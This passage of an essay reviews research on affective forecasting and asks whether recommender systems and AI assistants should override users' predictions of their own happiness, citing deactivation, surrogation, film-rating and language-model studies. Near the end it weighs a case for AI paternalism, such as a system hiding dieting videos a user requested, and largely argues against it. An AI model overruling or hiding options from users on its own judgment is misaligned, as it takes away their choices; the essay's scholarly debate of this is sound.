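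Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices, and gloomy forecasts could be one reason. Someone who expects as much misery from a break-up as the Texas students did might stay with a partner she would be happier without. But she might also stay out of loyalty, because of the children, or because she can't afford the rent alone. The coin-toss study links a choice to later happiness, but it doesn't show that a wrong forecast had held people back.

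Experiments with social media leave the same gap. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid American users about $100 to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, these users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the others and put a lower price on it.

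A 2025 follow-up by Allcott and a larger team, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, covered about 35,000 users before the 2020 presidential election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and doing the same with Instagram improved it by 0.04.

These strong experiments on how leaving social media affects people's feelings suggest that many users would feel very slightly better without it. They don't show that people stay because they expect it to make them happier. Users put a lower price on Facebook after a month away, which fits the idea that they had overrated it, but the break may also have broken a habit. Some people may accept a slightly worse mood in return for keeping up with the news, or because their choir arranges its rehearsals in a Facebook group.

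### Choosing something other than happiness

People sometimes choose the option they expect to make them less happy. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2012) described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about six.

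In about 83 percent of cases, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. The exceptions followed a pattern. For instance, more people said they would choose the higher salary than expected to be happier with it. People's predictions about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped explain what they would choose, even after the researchers accounted for predicted wellbeing.

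Forecasting errors can't explain these disagreements, because each person chose against their own forecast. However, the choices were hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more dutiful or ambitious than they would be if offered a real contract. The 83 percent figure also gives designers some support, because if people usually choose what they expect to make them happier, a bad enough forecast could often change the choice.

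Some choices that go against people's own forecasts look like mistakes. Hsee and Zhang describe people choosing between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a large one shaped like a cockroach. Most chose the large one, though most said they would enjoy the small one more. Hsee and Zhang attribute this to a habit of favouring whatever seems rational, such as getting more for one's money. A better forecast would not help, since these people already knew which chocolate they would enjoy more.

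Other such choices are sensible. In Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment, 22 of the 60 students took the poster they had ranked lower. The researchers suggest that some may already have owned an El Greco, or wanted a present for a roommate. A system that gave each student the higher-ranked poster would have predicted the students' tastes correctly but got these choices wrong.

A little algebra separates the cases. Let *f* be how much happier someone expects to be with option A than with option B, and *h* how much happier she would really be. Let *v* be the value she puts on A's other advantages, measured in the same units. She chooses A if *f + v* is above zero, and with a correct forecast she would choose it if *h + v* were above zero. She has therefore miswanted A only if

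*f + v > 0 > h + v*.

Suppose a woman expects the $140,000 job to make her 1 point less happy than the other job, and values being able to support her parents at 3 points. If the job actually makes her 2 points less happy, her forecast was wrong, but a correct one would have led her to the same choice, because −2 + 3 is still above zero. If she valued supporting her parents at only 1.5 points, the same error would have led her to choose the wrong job.

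The coin-toss and Facebook experiments estimate something close to *h*, and most forecasting studies measure the gap between *f* and *h*. Neither measures *v*, so neither can distinguish the two versions of this woman. A gap between what people choose and what makes them happiest is therefore not enough to show that they chose wrongly.

The designer's third premise is that forecasting errors change which option is best or whether it is worth choosing. The best evidence for this comes from purchases that depend on passing conditions such as the weather. For jobs, relationships and social media, there is evidence that some people would be happier if they chose differently, but little evidence that wrong forecasts are the reason. To rely on the premise in such cases, a system would need to know what else the user cares about, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

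## Can other people's reports or an algorithm predict better?

Even if a system has to ask the user what she cares about, it might predict better than she can how each option would make her feel. This is the designer's fourth premise. Evidence that people forecast badly can't establish it, because the system might forecast even worse.

A fair test compares the user's forecast and the system's with what she later reports. The daily forecasts in the study by Moeck and colleagues suggest that the system could make smaller errors than she does just by predicting her usual mood every time, but that wouldn't help her choose. To be useful, it has to rank her options better than she does. That may not be very hard, since people's forecasts for the next day are only weakly correlated with how they feel.

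### Asking a stranger

The simplest alternative to imagining an experience is asking someone who has had it, which psychologists call surrogation. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson published the best-known test of it in *Science* in 2009.

National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes how 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some of them saw the man's photograph and a short profile, which listed things like his height, hometown and favourite song, according to Time. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and then received the other information too, so they all went into the date knowing the same things. Those who had predicted from the other woman's rating missed by about half as much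 as those who had used the profile. (The paper's abstract, reproduced by Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, counts only 25 women, presumably because the other eight went first and supplied the ratings.)

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they were. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being each one. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one other student had felt after getting the least flattering type. Everyone then got that type, whose description said that such people's partners usually leave them for someone more suitable. Predictions based on the other student's reaction had errors 63 percent smaller than those based on the descriptions.

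Most people didn't believe this would work. After their dates, 75 percent of the women thought the profile would have given them the better prediction, and 84 percent thought it would do so for a future date. Another 63 students, who only heard about the personality experiment, also favoured the descriptions by a wide margin.

Both experiments are good evidence that a stranger's report can correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall, but much weaker evidence that it helps people rank their options correctly. The women given profiles had expected to enjoy their dates less than they did, so any woman's rating might have helped by showing that five minutes with a stranger is more fun than it sounds. The experiment had no group that saw a rating of a different man, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from knowing about this one. In the personality experiment, everyone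 got the same bad news, so another student's reaction could show roughly how bad it would feel, but not which students would mind most.

Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) said that asking a stranger would make readers "30 to 60 percent more likely" to predict their own experience accurately. National Geographic's figures measure how far forecasts missed, not how often they were right.

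A later paper, *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), is more cautious. It reports that people "sometimes" predict better from a stranger's reaction than from a description, and that a stranger is sometimes as good a guide as a friend. Wilson and Gilbert were both co-authors, so it is a useful follow-up but not an independent replication.

### When a stranger's report should fail

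The Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) presents it as a general lesson that someone else's enjoyment is more informative than anything about the experience itself. Gilbert and his co-authors were more careful in the *Science* paper. In the passage that Bownds reproduces, they write that surrogation (relying on another person's report) predicts better than imagination when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse when the opposite is true. They add that nobody knows which case is more typical of everyday life.

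Some arithmetic makes the condition precise. Suppose people's enjoyment of the same thing varies with a standard deviation of *σ*, and a user copies the rating of a randomly chosen stranger. Her typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) is then

*√2 × σ*.

If she copies the average of *n* strangers instead, it is

*σ × √(1 + 1/n)*.

Averaging more reports reduces the prediction error, but never below *σ*, because even a perfect average doesn't show how this user differs from other people. The table uses invented values for the spread of reactions and the user's own error, on a scale from 0 to 100.

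| Experience | Spread of people's reactions (*σ*) | Miss using own forecast | Miss using one stranger | Miss using 100 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute date | 10 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Night at the opera | 30 | 16 | 42 | 30 |

One stranger's report is a better guide to how much the user will enjoy the date than the user's own imagination. But the user can predict their enjoyment of the opera better than a hundred strangers' reports can, because some people love opera, others can't stand it, and most people already know whether they like it.

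A stranger's report also has the advantage of covering everything that happened, including what a forecaster would leave out. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, describe an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. People who knew what the prize was did badly at predicting their feelings, arguably because they pictured the prize and forgot about the task. Those who knew only how someone else had felt at the end predicted accurately.

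Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about the event as well. Walsh and Ayton asked students to imagine living with kidney disease for a year, and analysed 591 answers. Some students read about dialysis, some learned only that ten patients with an unnamed condition rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, and some got both kinds of information. Students given only the patients' rating predicted the most happiness, those given only the medical description predicted the least, and those given both fell in between. Even the students given only the rating expected to be less happy than the patients were.

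None of these students developed kidney disease. Walsh and Ayton counted a forecast as accurate if it was close to the patients' average, which assumes that the patients' reports are a good guide to how the students would feel. The experiments are better evidence of how much people use such reports than of whether they should. In a second study, the researchers made up a rating of 2.5, and the students' forecasts fell accordingly. An assistant that gave users false averages could probably shift their expectations too.

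People followed the report just as closely when the number of patients was 10 as when it was 1,000. This is more sensible than it looks, because by the formula above, relying on ten reports instead of a thousand makes a person's error only about 5 percent larger.

A more serious problem with reports about major decisions is that they usually come from people who chose the experience. Someone wondering whether to move to the countryside can ask people who did, but they moved because they expected to like it, and those who hated it may have moved back. The speed-daters' reports largely avoided this problem, since the women didn't choose their dates. Rare events are harder still to predict this way. A user thinking of leaving a career in law to look after a brother with dementia may find no one who has done it, and anyone they do find may differ from them in ways that matter more than what they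 share. Reports given years later will also include any errors in the person's memory.

### Similar users and the films they like

A recommender system can reduce the problem of differing tastes by choosing its strangers carefully. It helps to think of a person's enjoyment of something as a sum:

*enjoyment = quality of the option + how easily this person is pleased + fit between the two*.

The average of other people's ratings estimates an option's quality. How easily a person is pleased doesn't affect her choice, because it raises her rating of every option by the same amount. Fit explains why one person loves opera and another leaves at the interval. Many recommenders estimate fit with collaborative filtering, a form of surrogation that uses better-matched surrogates. It finds users whose past ratings resemble hers and predicts that she will like what they liked.

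The method needs many past ratings. These are easy to get for films, but few people marry or change careers often enough for a system to learn their tastes this way.

Film sites also offer a rare chance to compare a system's predictions with users' own. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) records what users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, expected to think of films between March 2023 and May 2024. A row on the homepage showed each user eight films. Users could predict how they would rate any film they hadn't seen, from half a star to five stars, and say how sure they were. Three films came at random from a monthly pool, four came from the 100 the site predicted the user would like best, and one was a recent release.

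The site made just over three million requests and received 28,457 predictions, a response rate of less than 1 percent. About one user in seven answered at least once. Those who did had rated more than 500 films each on average, so they knew far more about films than most people do.

The answers look sensible, since users were surer about popular films and more likely to watch films they expected to like. But Aridor and colleagues don't report whether users' expectations or the site's predictions came closer to the ratings users later gave. They released the data mainly so other researchers could build recommenders that take expectations into account.

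Even with these data, a fair comparison would be difficult. Suppose a user expects to give a film two stars and the site predicts four and a half. A designer wants to know which prediction is right in cases like this, but the user will probably never watch the film. A comparison limited to films that people chose to watch would leave out most of these disagreements. To include them, researchers would have to pay some users to watch films they expected to dislike.

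The user's expectation may also already reflect the system's prediction. An earlier field experiment by the same team found that MovieLens recommendations change what users expect of a film. Researchers would need to record the expectation before the site recommended anything, and hide the site's prediction until the user had rated the film.

A system could also predict a user's ratings almost perfectly and still not help her, if it only recommended films she was going to watch anyway. In the model that Aridor and colleagues use, a user watches the film she expects to like best, so a recommendation is worthless unless it changes which film that is.

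### Why a film rating is not wellbeing

A system that made better predictions here would have shown that it can predict ratings. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) distinguishes three things that designers often conflate: attitudes, emotions and moods. An attitude is a stable judgement, such as liking a film, and is mainly what a star rating records. An emotion is a short, intense response to something specific, while a mood is more diffuse and lasts longer.

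Someone may give five stars to a film about a famine that leaves her miserable all evening, and three to a silly comedy that cheers her up after a bad day. Neither rating reflects the sleep she loses if she starts a film at eleven. Over a year, watching the best-rated film every night could easily be worse for her than a mixture of films, friends and early nights. Hasan and Bunescu call for datasets that cover a wider range of feelings, which would help predict how a film will affect her that evening, but not how a year of such choices will affect her wellbeing.

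### Language models and life satisfaction

Language models might overcome the shortage of ratings, since they can predict someone's wellbeing directly from a description of her circumstances. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested this on survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models each person's age, income, health, job, country and other details, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

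The language models' predictions were off by between 1.57 and 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, a standard statistical method. Regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to four-fifths of the survey, while the language models had no training for the task. The language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) were also small or old by current standards, so newer ones may well do better.

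The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, who would presumably be the priority for a system built to promote wellbeing. The models also did worse in poorer countries with less internet access. In the survey, the national differences that remained after accounting for people's individual circumstances ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' predicted differences mostly stayed within half a point either way. For example, they missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans and Colombians and the very low satisfaction of Ethiopians.

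The researchers then told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions. Its predictions for four African countries improved, though a gap remained. Its predictions also changed for countries the statement hadn't mentioned, so a designer who corrects a model for one group needs to check its predictions for the others.

Some of the models' mistakes look like human ones. The models exaggerated how much less satisfied people are if they are unemployed or in poor health, much as healthy people exaggerate the misery of dialysis patients. Most of the models also overstated the benefit of education. But the models understated the difference that income makes.

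Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how people write about a subject. To test this, they showed the models invented research papers in which, for instance, hearing unicorn voices went with higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with lower. Three of the four models then gave intermediate predictions for statements whose wording fell between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles, although the papers didn't mention them. The researchers also warn that models may repeat widely cited but weak findings. For example, a model trained on many retellings of the 1978 lottery study could predict that a large windfall won't make a user more satisfied, when the much better Swedish evidence suggests it will.

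The models in this study predicted how satisfied people already were, which anyone can find out by asking them, so the study doesn't test the fourth premise. A system that overrules a user about a new job needs to predict better than she can how taking it would change her satisfaction.

The size of the models' errors doesn't answer that question either. Much of a 1.6-point error may come from things the survey left out, such as a cheerful temperament, which would affect her satisfaction in either job and so cancel out when the system compares them. But the models also exaggerate the effects of unemployment and illness, and those errors would not cancel out. If a model overestimates how much worse life is without work, the system may advise someone against leaving a job she would be better off without.

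A model that knew the user's history could predict better, but much of its apparent success might come from knowing what she is usually like. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), stable differences between students accounted for 53 to 91 percent of the variation in their weekly health data, depending on the measure. The students' short written notes about their concerns explained at most another 3.7 percent. The notes were typically three words long and the outcomes included sleep as well as mood, so a system that reads a user's messages all day might learn much more. Its designers should still report how much more accurate its predictions are than simply using the user's own average, because high overall accuracy could mean only that it can tell cheerful people from gloomy ones.

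### Advice that people followed

Another way to judge a system is to let it advise people and see how they feel afterwards. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They randomly assigned 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK, to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, people discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, and in the ninth, the control, they talked about hobbies and interests.

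Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, whose chatbot talked about hobbies but also made suggestions, 59.5 percent said the same. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62 percent reported following the advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said yes to be agreeable.

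Their wellbeing did not rise more than the control group's. Immediately after the conversation, it was 0.09 lower than the control group's on a score that combined several questionnaires. Talking about a problem didn't necessarily leave people feeling worse than before, because the hobby conversations had temporarily lifted the control group's wellbeing. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so a substantial advantage over chatting about hobbies is unlikely.

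Half of the advice conversations used personal information participants had given beforehand. Participants in these conversations followed the advice slightly more often than those who got generic advice (77.7 percent against 73.6), and their wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. The personal information seems to have helped a little, but even this group did no better than the people who had talked about their hobbies.

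People who followed the personal advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies. People who act on advice may be more motivated or have easier problems, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to follow it. In both groups, followers also rated the advice about one point more helpful on a five-point scale than non-followers did. If a system had been trained on such ratings, its personal advice would have appeared to work.

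AI may still be able to give advice that improves people's lives. The trial tested one conversation with a model from May 2024, and a good career decision may take longer than three weeks to improve someone's wellbeing. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether doing so was better than thinking the problem over alone. Neither GPT-4o nor the participants forecast how any option would turn out. The trial is therefore better evidence of AI's influence than of its ability to predict wellbeing. When most people follow a system's advice, there is more reason to check that its predictions are right.

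Experts' opinions of advice can't replace measuring its effects. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, including for effectiveness, but they were judging the quality of the text. The British trial shows that people can receive safe advice, follow it and feel no better than people who talked about gardening or football.

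More recently, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied longer use by having 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some versions of the model used an intake survey or summaries of earlier conversations, and one used no personal information. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The study's main questions were about closeness, reliance and what people disclose, not whether the advice improved their relationships. The paper also describes an earlier trial in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on users' social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see it as a friend.

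### Enjoyment tonight and wellbeing in five years

The fourth premise is plausible for brief, common experiences that many people have already reported on. A system with thousands of ratings from similar users could well predict how much a user will enjoy a restaurant she has never visited better than she can. The speed-dating experiment gives some support for this, although it tested only small groups and a single rating. Her own prediction may be hard to improve on for something she has done many times, such as her usual Sunday run.

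The evidence does not justify assuming that a system predicts long-term wellbeing better than the user does. People's own forecasts of it are imperfect, but a system has the same difficulty learning from its mistakes. It can check a predicted film rating the same evening, whereas it would have to wait five years to check a prediction about a marriage, and it would never observe how the user would have felt if she had stayed single.

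Researchers could still test the premise for some larger decisions by adapting Levitt's coin-toss study. Before the toss, people who couldn't decide whether to leave a job would forecast their life satisfaction in six months if they left and if they stayed. The system would make the same two forecasts in secret. Because the coin influences who leaves, the researchers could estimate how much difference leaving made to the people the coin swayed, and see whether the users or the system had predicted that difference more accurately.

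## How much weight a system should give the user's own forecast

Suppose a test shows that the user's and the system's predictions of how satisfied she would be in a new job are both informative. The designer can average the two, which usually gives a better prediction than either alone. The prediction that is usually closer should get more weight.

### Averaging two predictions

The numbers in the next two parts are illustrative. Assume that neither prediction is biased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average. Assume also that the errors are independent, so that knowing how far one prediction missed tells us nothing about the other. Let *σ_u* be the standard deviation of the user's errors and *σ_s* that of the system's. If the user's prediction gets a weight of *w* and the system's gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

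*w²σ_u² + (1 − w)²σ_s²*.

This is smallest when

*w = σ_s² / (σ_u² + σ_s²)*.

The user's weight is the system's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. If the errors have standard deviations of 2 for the user and 3 for the system, her weight is 9/13, or about 0.69. If she expects a job to score 7 and the system expects 4, the best combined prediction is about 6.1.

The combined prediction has errors with a standard deviation of about 1.7, compared with 2 for the user's alone, so a system that predicts worse than she does can still improve her prediction. If the standard deviations were reversed, 2 for the system and 3 for her, her forecast should still get a weight of 0.31. The designer's fourth premise, that the system predicts better, would therefore not justify ignoring her forecast even if it were true.

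The errors will rarely be independent, because a surprise such as a company takeover makes both predictions wrong. In the first example, the user's error variance is 4 and the system's is 9. Suppose 3 units of each come from surprises that affect both predictions equally. The weights then depend only on the remaining 1 and 6, so the user's weight rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, and the combined prediction is barely better than hers alone. If the shared part were 4, the system's prediction would add nothing.

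A system can also share its user's mistaken beliefs, as language models seemed to in tests by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. If the user's and the system's predictions are both a point too high, any weighted average of them will also be a point too high.

When only the user is biased and the designer knows by how much, the system can subtract the bias before averaging. If the designer knows that her bias is typically 1 point but not which direction it runs, the system should add the square of the bias to her error variance, which lowers her weight from 9/13 to 9/14, or about 0.64.

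A designer also has to estimate the variances from past predictions. The correct weight is 0.69, but an estimate based on only ten checked predictions each from the user and the system could easily fall anywhere from under 0.4 to about 0.9. The rule is therefore least reliable for rare decisions such as marriage.

The rule also covers only how the user will feel, and not the other things she cares about.

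### Correcting everyone by the average

Suppose a designer learns that users overestimate their enjoyment by 1 point on average, and has the system subtract 1 point from every forecast. But bias varies between users, say along a bell curve with an average of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.5.

Subtracting a point reduces a user's bias only if she was overestimating by more than half a point. Someone who overestimated by 0.4 now underestimates by 0.6, and someone who already underestimated by 1 now underestimates by 2. On these assumptions, the correction increases the bias of about 37 percent of users. This includes the roughly 25 percent who were already underestimating, whose forecasts the system moves in the wrong direction.

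The designer might never notice the harm, because the correction looks successful overall. The average bias falls to zero, and the average squared bias falls from 3.25 to 2.25. The designer would have to check the same people repeatedly to find the harm. Most forecasting studies instead report an average error across people who each made one forecast or a few.

A better correction combines the average user's bias with the user's own record. Suppose a user's ten past forecasts were half a point too low on average, and her individual forecasts vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. With these numbers, the estimate of her bias should give about 85 percent of the weight to her own record and the rest to the average user's bias. The system would then raise her next forecast by about a quarter of a point instead of lowering it by a full point. This works only if her past forecasts were about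 similar things. Her forecasts about restaurants may be a poor guide to her bias about moving abroad.

### What users click, say and later endorse

Existing recommenders mostly don't ask users for forecasts, so they have none to weigh. They infer what people want from what people do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills the bowl after a guest finishes the potato chips, when the guest may have been hoping the host would move it out of reach.

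In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each post or video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the forward-looking side decides whether to stay. Each item is worth *v* to the forward-looking side until it has had enough, and there is a probability *q* after each item that it still wants more. Every item also costs the user time worth *W*. On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items but consumes a further *p*/(1 − *p*), so her net benefit from a visit is

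*v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]*.

In an invented example with *q* = 0.8, *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the user wants five items. If *p* is 0.5, she consumes six and gains 9. If the platform finds more compulsive videos and *p* rises to 0.9, she consumes 14 and gains 1. Once *p* passes about 0.91, visits leave her with a net loss and she stops coming. A platform that measured only visit length would have seen steady improvement until she left.

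The user in this model makes no forecasting error. Her forward-looking side knows how long she is likely to stay and how much worse off it will leave her, but that side is not always in control. Regret about an evening of scrolling is therefore weak evidence that people mispredict their feelings. If the model is right, designers should put less trust in clicks and more in what users say when they are thinking ahead, which is the opposite of what would support the designer's argument.

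Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how much time users want to spend on a platform with how much they actually spend. They also suggest adding breaks, since people who leave as soon as a break appears were probably staying on impulse. But they warn against simply minimising unwanted use, because a platform could achieve that by driving everyone away.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when users say what they want to see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Users then rated every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

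The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, which the researchers had predicted. A platform that measured only happiness would have concluded that its algorithm was good for people.

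Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets that each user most wanted to see more of. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have favoured tweets that users already agreed with. This list was an exploratory addition based on users' actual answers, which a working recommender would have to predict. Users answered after reading each tweet, so the study supports relying on people's judgements of what they have just seen but doesn't test their forecasts.

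A judgement made even later may be better. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) propose showing people a summary of their past month's recommendations and use, letting them reflect, and then asking how well it matched their goals. Some technology companies have used versions of this, which they call "the regret test". People may misremember how they felt at the time, but they can also consider things other than feelings, such as whether they learned anything.

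A system can also withhold a recommendation when its prediction is too uncertain. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines the net benefit of an outing as the enjoyment minus the burden of getting there. Under one of its two rules, the system recommends an outing only if the net benefit is likely enough to be positive. Suppose it predicts a net benefit of 2 points from a restaurant across town, with a standard error of 3. The chance that the trip is worth making is about 75 percent, so a system that requires 80 percent would not recommend it. If the standard error were 1, the chance would be about 98 percent and the system would recommend the trip.

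Under the other rule, the system stays silent if it expects the user to do much worse by following its recommendation than by taking her best alternative. The paper describes this alternative as what she would have found on her own, but its formula uses the best of all available activities. The formula is stricter, because people rarely find the best option unaided. A system following it might withhold a restaurant suggestion that would have improved her evening because a much better restaurant exists, even if she would be unlikely to find that one herself.

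Under both rules, the system's uncertainty is a reason to leave the choice to the user, which seems right. But the paper tests them only on simulated travellers, whose enjoyment the researchers defined themselves. The hard part is estimating how much a real person will enjoy an outing, and a simulation can't show that a system can do that.

### What AI companies say their models should do

An AI assistant can also discuss a decision with the user. OpenAI sets out how its models should do this in the Model Spec, its public description of their intended behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.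 Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec about a user who is about to send an angry email that the model expects her to regret. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations she may have overlooked and help her reflect, but the model must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what a user "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own.

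This amounts to rejecting the fifth premise, that a system may act on its own prediction against the user's. The passage concerns predictions of what a user would decide after reflection, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to predictions of how she would feel. If someone has thought carefully and still chooses a less pleasant year to look after a parent, a forecast of her mood doesn't override her decision.

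Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is arguably one of them, since a short delay does little harm and almost everyone has regretted sending such an email. That example is less helpful for handling someone who wants dieting videos and may have an eating disorder. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is evidence of what the company intends and not of how its models behave.

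Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. An approach based on character may let the model decide more of how to balance wellbeing and agency. This could help in unusual cases but would make the model's behaviour harder to predict.

### Overruling people for their own good

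The case for acting against a user's forecast is strongest when the system can predict a regret that she can't. Someone ordering a heavy coat on a freezing day, for example, would probably be grateful for a warning that she might regret it. If a user ignores such a warning about a decision with much worse consequences, it can seem callous to let her go ahead out of respect for a forecast that is very likely wrong.

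Defenders of paternalism can add that a recommender can't avoid influencing people. It has to put something at the top of the list, and an order based on clicks is no more neutral than one based on wellbeing. This is a good reason to consider wellbeing when ranking options, but a much weaker reason to hide an option that the user has asked for. She can scroll past a ranking she disagrees with, but she can't choose an option she isn't shown.

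People sometimes want a system to restrain them, like the guest who hopes the host will move the chips out of reach. If a user asks an app to lock her out at eleven and it stays locked at midnight, it is following her own considered instruction, so the lockout doesn't depend on the fifth premise.

Two arguments from autonomy apply here. One is that people should decide for themselves because they usually know more about their own lives. This argument weakens as systems learn more about their users, and someone who accepts only this argument should be willing to let a sufficiently accurate system take over. The other is that a person is entitled to run her own life even when she runs it badly. Anyone who accepts this second argument should not let a system take over, however accurate its predictions have been.

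People also have aims other than happiness. When they choose the option they expect to make them less happy, as some did in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, a system that overruled them would not be correcting a forecasting error.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the system was right to overrule a user, because her later approval is poor evidence. If people make the best of whatever they are stuck with, as Gilbert and Ebert's students seemed to, she might say she was glad whichever option she got.

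The company running the system may also profit from finding that its users are mistaken. Suppose a video service finds that subscribers who want to cancel underestimate how much they will miss it. This might be true, but the company has far less reason to look for subscribers who overestimate how much they will miss it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) recognises this kind of conflict and says that the company intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But people who work for the company still have to decide which time on the site is beneficial.

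Outsiders can check such promises only if companies publish results. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe how Facebook changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it used as a proxy for wellbeing. By the time they wrote, Facebook had published nothing about whether users were better off. A company that wanted people to trust its corrections could require the same evidence for corrections that increase its revenue as for corrections that reduce it, and let outside researchers examine both.

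### Five ways to use a prediction

When a system predicts that a user's forecast is wrong, it can do several things short of overruling her, and most of them require much less evidence than overruling her would.

| Intervention | Example | Evidence the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Telling a commuter how often people who try to start a conversation succeed | The information is true and relevant to her choice |
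| Asking afterwards | Asking whether an evening of videos was worth the time | The question measures what the system aims to improve |
| Reversible trial | Suggesting a month without an app | The trial resembles the lasting change, and going back is easy |
| Default | Leaving autoplay off unless the user turns it on | Most users err in the same direction, and the rest can easily opt out |
| Overriding | Hiding dieting videos that a user has asked for | All five premises hold for this user and this choice |

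Giving users information can harm them even when it leaves the choice to them. Walsh and Ayton shifted students' forecasts with a made-up average, and most people in the British trial of GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. A designer should check both that the information is true and that users' choices turn out better after they receive it.

Asking afterwards is the only one of the five that needs almost no prior evidence, and it produces the evidence the others need. But it comes too late to help the person who has already sold her house, and it can help the next person only if the two are similar enough.

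Trials let the user and the system test their predictions against the same experience. But a trial can mislead in either direction. The first month in a new city may be lonely or exciting for reasons that would pass. If Gilbert and Ebert are right, people may also like something less while they can still give it back, so a trial could make a permanent move look worse than it would be.

The 37 percent in the earlier example matters in practice when a system sets defaults. A default that suits the average user will be wrong for many others, and it does little damage only if those people notice and change it. Designers should therefore measure who opts out, not just how many. They should also check that changing the setting has a real effect. Stray and colleagues note in their 2022 synthesis that fake controls can make users more satisfied without improving anything, so users' sense of control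 is poor evidence that they have it.

Overriding a user's forecast also requires the system to classify the user correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of users have an eating disorder, and that a system detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 18 who have the disorder and 49 who don't. If it hides dieting videos from everyone it flags, nearly three-quarters of the people affected don't have the disorder. Offering all 67 a link to a helpline would reach the same 18 people and impose much less on the other 49.

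### Showing people their old forecasts

One way a system could inform a user is to save what she expected, ask how it turned out, and show her both before her next similar decision. Saving the forecast is useful because people often can't remember what they expected, as Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) found in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*

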